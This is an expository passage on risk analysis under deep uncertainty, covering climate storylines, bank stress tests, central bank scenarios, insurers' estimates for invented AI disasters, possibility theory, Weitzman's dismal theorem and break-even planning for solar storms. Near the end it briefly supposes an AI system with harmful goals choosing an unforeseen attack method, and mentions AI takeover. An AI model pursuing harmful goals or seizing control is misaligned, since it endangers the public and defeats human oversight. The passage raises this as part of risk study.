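Planners can also take one physically possible disaster and work out what it would do to a particular city, road or power grid. *Storylines* (Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues, 2018) defines a storyline as a past or plausible future event whose steps are physically consistent with one another, and does not give it a probability. *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* explains that storylines let planners ask what a measure would achieve in several plausible futures, instead of which future will happen.

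Shepherd and colleagues describe a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. Heavy snow fell, then warm, very moist air brought rain. The rain and melted snow caused floods and mudflows that blocked roads and a tunnel. Forecasters had not predicted the event, because their models could not represent a local air current that brought more than three times as much rain to one side of a valley as to the other. Engineers later built a dyke to protect the tunnel.

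Planners can also ask how the same event would unfold in a warmer climate. The air would carry more moisture, and rain would probably fall on snow less often in autumn and more often in winter. In winter, frozen ground would absorb less water, which would worsen the flooding, but the colder snow would melt less easily. *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* applies a similar method to the heatwave of July 2019, when the temperature in the Netherlands passed 40 °C for the first time. It reports that the same heatwave could reach 45 °C in a world 2 °C warmer. A hospital near Eindhoven could use that figure to test its cooling system without knowing how often such heat will occur.

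New York had studies of this kind before Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012. A 1995 report had identified the subway stations most at risk, and later studies simulated floods from particular storms. Even so, the city's transit authority opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection. Sandy flooded the station, which did not reopen until 2017, after repairs that cost about as much as building it. But the studies helped the authority prepare for the storm. Workers removed electrical signal equipment from tunnels likely to flood, and most of the subway was running again within a week. Shepherd and colleagues think it could otherwise have taken a month.

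The studies therefore helped more with cheap preparations than with expensive ones, which is a general weakness of storylines. To justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars, officials need some idea of how likely the flood is, and a storyline does not provide one. Insurers and disaster funds also need probabilities to set prices and reserves. Planners who concentrate on one vivid event may also overlook others that are just as plausible.

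### Stress tests and central banks

A stress test applies a scenario to a system to see whether it fails, without using the scenario's probability. Bank supervisors, for example, calculate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans and 10 in capital, and its supervisor requires at least 4 in capital. If the bank loses 8% of its loans in the scenario, it has 2 in capital left and must raise 2 more. The supervisor can also work backwards, again without a probability, and find that the bank falls below the minimum if it loses more than 6% of its loans.

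Central banks also use scenarios to decide on interest rates. In a survey of 25 central banks, the share using scenarios rose from about 25% before the pandemic to about 45% in 2025 (cited in Adrian, Luciani and colleagues, 2026, *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*). In April 2025 the Bank of Canada published two scenarios instead of a single forecast and gave no probabilities, because it considered American trade policy too uncertain. The Bank of England replaced its main forecast with three scenarios in April 2026, during an energy shock.

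A scenario can be too mild. In December 2007, as a recession was beginning, staff at the US Federal Reserve forecast growth of 1.3% for 2008 and prepared seven alternative scenarios. In the worst of these, a "credit crunch", the economy shrank by 0.4%. The actual downturn was much worse. The staff had built every scenario with the same model, which did not include bank runs or forced sales of assets.

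Adrian and colleagues propose a way to check whether a set of scenarios is broad enough. They start with a separate forecast that gives a probability to every level of growth, and then find the mixture of scenarios that comes closest to it:

mixture = w₀ × main forecast + w₁ × scenario 1 + w₂ × scenario 2 + …

The scenarios' weights add up to 1. If even the best mixture fits poorly, the scenarios leave out something important. The team tried this with the 2007 scenarios and two forecasts from that time. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who were in daily contact with financial markets, put the chance of a shrinking economy at about 25%. A survey of professional forecasters implied 7%. The credit crunch scenario had a weight of 24% in the mixture that best matched the New York forecast, but only 1% in the one that best matched the survey. Even the best mixture overlapped with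 the New York forecast by only about 69%, so the method would have shown that the scenarios were too mild, but only to someone who already trusted the more pessimistic forecast.

Adrian and colleagues also caution that the weights are not usually the scenarios' probabilities. They are probabilities only if all the forecasts come from one model and the scenarios cover every possibility without overlapping.

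### Invented disasters and insurers' estimates

For new technologies, people may not even know which disasters to consider. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group invent detailed scenarios of disasters involving advanced AI and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each would happen and how much it would cost.

The idea of using detailed scenarios to estimate losses comes from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One of its scenarios is a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the amount of explosive and the wind direction specified. In Carpenter and colleagues' AI example, a terrorist uses a model to design a nerve agent, makes it in a school or company laboratory, and leaves traces of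 it in subway cars that 5,000 people use that morning. A detailed scenario also suggests where someone could intervene, for example by monitoring requests to the model or checking laboratories for missing supplies.

The estimates combine in the usual way for insurance:

expected yearly loss = Σ (yearly frequency × average loss)

Suppose underwriters think a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each year and would cost $20 billion. The disaster adds $20 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst who considers only past events would leave out that $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that such an analyst may think of some disasters without a formal process, so the benefit of the process depends on how many the analyst would otherwise miss.

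Keeping the groups separate is meant to let underwriters judge a frightening story sceptically and give it a very low frequency. This should help against exaggeration, but it does not make the estimates accurate. Underwriters can compare their hurricane estimates with later claims, but they have no claims from an AI disaster. The mathematical model assumes that the underwriters' errors average out to zero. If they all misjudge how well AI can help a terrorist, the errors will not cancel, however many scenarios they consider.

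The level of detail causes another problem. The chance of an attack at one street corner on one morning is practically zero, so underwriters must treat the story as an example of a wider class of attacks. The estimated frequency then depends on how wide they make that class, which is the reference class problem again. Underwriters must also avoid counting the same attack in two classes. Carpenter and colleagues add that publishing the scenarios could give terrorists ideas, and that an AI system with harmful goals might choose a method nobody had imagined. They suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy would make it harder for groups to learn from one another.

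### Possibility in place of probability

Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, suggests giving two numbers between 0 and 1 when there is too little evidence for a single probability. Possibility, written Π, measures how plausible an event is. Necessity, written N, measures how certain it is:

N(event) = 1 − Π(no event)

In possibility theory, if a flood has a possibility of 0.7 and no flood has a possibility of 1, the flood's necessity is 0. The evidence makes a flood plausible but gives no certainty that one will happen. The flood's probability lies between its necessity and its possibility, here between 0% and 70%. The two possibilities need not add up to 1, as probabilities must.

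Lawson's example is ozone pollution in the Uinta Basin in Utah, where deep snow and still air trap fumes from oil and gas production in winter. A computer applies rules written by experts, such as "if the snow is deep and the wind is calm, ozone will be high". It scores how well the weather fits "deep" and "calm". If the snow scores 0.6 for "deep" and the wind scores 0.8 for "calm", the rule gives high ozone a possibility of 0.6, the lower of the two scores.

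Lawson argues that forecasters can warn that an event is possible before they can estimate its probability. Such a warning helps people who would suffer badly from the event and can protect themselves cheaply. It helps less with decisions about expensive protection, because if the probability could be anywhere between 0% and 60%, either spending nothing or spending a great deal could be justified. The upper limit also depends on the quality of the rules used to set it. An expert's definition of "deep" snow does not automatically set a limit on the probability of ozone, and experts may not know which rules to write for an event with no precedent.

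### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme losses

In 2009 Martin Weitzman argued that when the probability of the worst outcomes is unknown, they could outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, even if they are very unlikely. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

An extra dollar is worth more to people when they are poorer. Economists often assume that its value is proportional to 1/income^η, where η measures how strongly people dislike large losses. If η is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen to a tenth of what it was. To decide how much to give up now to protect the future, an economist multiplies the value of a dollar in each possible future by the probability of that future, and adds the results.

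Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that income falls to a tenth, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, a 1 in a million chance that it falls to a thousandth, and so on. Each disaster adds 1 to the total, about as much as the ordinary future in which income does not fall, so the total grows without limit as the economist includes worse and worse disasters. If the chances fall faster, to 1 in 1,000, 1 in a million and so on, the disasters add 0.1, 0.01 and so on, which comes to only about 0.11.

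The other part of the argument is that limited evidence causes the slower fall. If we know how wide a bell curve is, the chance of a result drops very quickly as the result gets more extreme. If we have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, the chance drops much more slowly. More observations reduce this problem but do not remove it. Weitzman argued that economists must limit the worst loss somehow, for example by deciding how much society would pay to avoid extinction, and that their answer about how much to spend on preventing climate change may depend mostly on the limit they choose. He did not think that society should spend an infinite amount.

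William Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the value of an extra dollar to rise without limit as income approaches zero. People who felt that way would give up almost everything to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, but real people accept small risks of death every day. The same reasoning would apply to asteroids and other unlikely disasters, and society cannot spend nearly all its income on each of them. Nordhaus also argued that governments can learn, so a climate catastrophe would require high climate sensitivity, severe damage, and governments that failed to respond as the evidence came in.

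Nordhaus makes a strong case against an infinite result, but a weaker one against a very large result that depends on an arbitrary limit. His argument about learning works best for slow disasters such as warming, where governments may have decades to respond. A grid operator may have less than a day to respond to a solar storm.

### A plan that pays under most assumptions

Sometimes a decision is clear even though the forecasts are very uncertain. Oughton and colleagues worked with New Zealand's grid operator, Transpower, to compare ways of protecting the country from an extreme solar storm. They estimated that such a storm could cost NZ$3.45 billion in lost output if the operator did nothing in advance.

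In the cheapest plans, engineers work out beforehand which lines and transformers to disconnect, so that less of the storm's current flows through the grid. This would take seven engineers about four weeks, cost NZ$250,000 and avoid NZ$30 million of losses. For NZ$500,000, the engineers would also plan how to separate a large aluminium smelter and the hydroelectric station that supplies it from the rest of the grid. The two measures together would avoid NZ$370 million of losses.

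These figures assume that the storm happens. To find how likely it must be for the combined plan to pay for itself, we divide the cost by the loss avoided:

break-even chance = 0.5 million / 370 million ≈ 0.135%

If the plan remains useful for ten years, it is worth its cost when the chance of such a storm in that time is more than 0.135%. This is about 0.0135% a year, or one storm every 7,400 years. The lowest central estimate for a storm like the one in 1859 was 0.33% per decade, more than twice the break-even chance. The comparison is rough, because the storm in the New Zealand study may be rarer or more common than one like the 1859 storm.

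The result is less secure if the plan costs more or achieves less:

- With a second method of valuing lost electricity, Oughton and colleagues put the avoided loss at about NZ$160 million. The break-even chance then rises to 0.31% per decade.
- The plan assumes that the smelter's substation will block storm currents in two of its transformers, but the NZ$500,000 covers only the engineers' time. Two blocking devices at NZ$2 million each, the price used elsewhere in the study, would raise the break-even chance to about 1.2%.
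- If there is only a 50% chance that operators receive a warning and carry out the plan in time, the break-even chance doubles.

On the other hand, the estimated benefit leaves out damage to the smelter. If it loses power for more than four hours, the molten aluminium solidifies, and replacing the equipment would cost about NZ$500 million. Including this in the avoided loss would lower the break-even chance to about 0.5% per decade, even with the cost of the blocking devices included. Most estimates of the chance of a storm like that of 1859 are above this, although the lowest is not.

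The main objection to choosing plans that work under a wide range of assumptions is that doing so does not settle how much to spend. A cheap plan may be clearly worthwhile, but so may cheap plans against many other hazards, and there is always a more expensive plan that would give more protection. One reply is to calculate the break-even chance separately for each additional step. Oughton and colleagues also considered putting blocking devices at 12 substations or at 34. Each row of the table gives the cost and benefit of adding that step to the ones above it, using the study's main loss estimates and a period of ten years.

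| Step | Extra cost (NZ$) | Extra loss avoided (NZ$) | Break-even chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan which equipment to disconnect | 0.25 million | 30 million | 0.8% |
| Plan how to separate the smelter | 0.25 million | 340 million | 0.07% |
| Blocking devices at 12 substations | 24.25 million | 1.6 billion | 1.5% |
| Blocking devices at 22 more | 44 million | 360 million | 12% |

Someone who puts the chance of the storm at 0.33% per decade would pay for the two plans together but not for any blocking devices. At 3%, protecting the first 12 substations is also worthwhile, but protecting the other 22 is worthwhile only at about 12%. If the storm happens, protecting all 34 would return an average of NZ$34 for every NZ$1 spent, according to the study, but protecting the last 22 would return only about NZ$8.

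The devices would probably last longer than ten years, and if they worked for 40, the break-even chance would fall to about 0.4% per decade for the first 12 substations and 3.2% for the rest. The disagreement about how often extreme storms happen therefore matters little for the engineers' plans, somewhat for the first set of devices, and a great deal for the second.

Break-even calculations don't require a probability for the event, but they require an estimate of how much loss each measure would prevent. Engineers can estimate this for a power grid, even if their results differ by a factor of two. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much a given safety measure would reduce the harm from an AI takeover, so the break-even probability would be as uncertain as the consequences.
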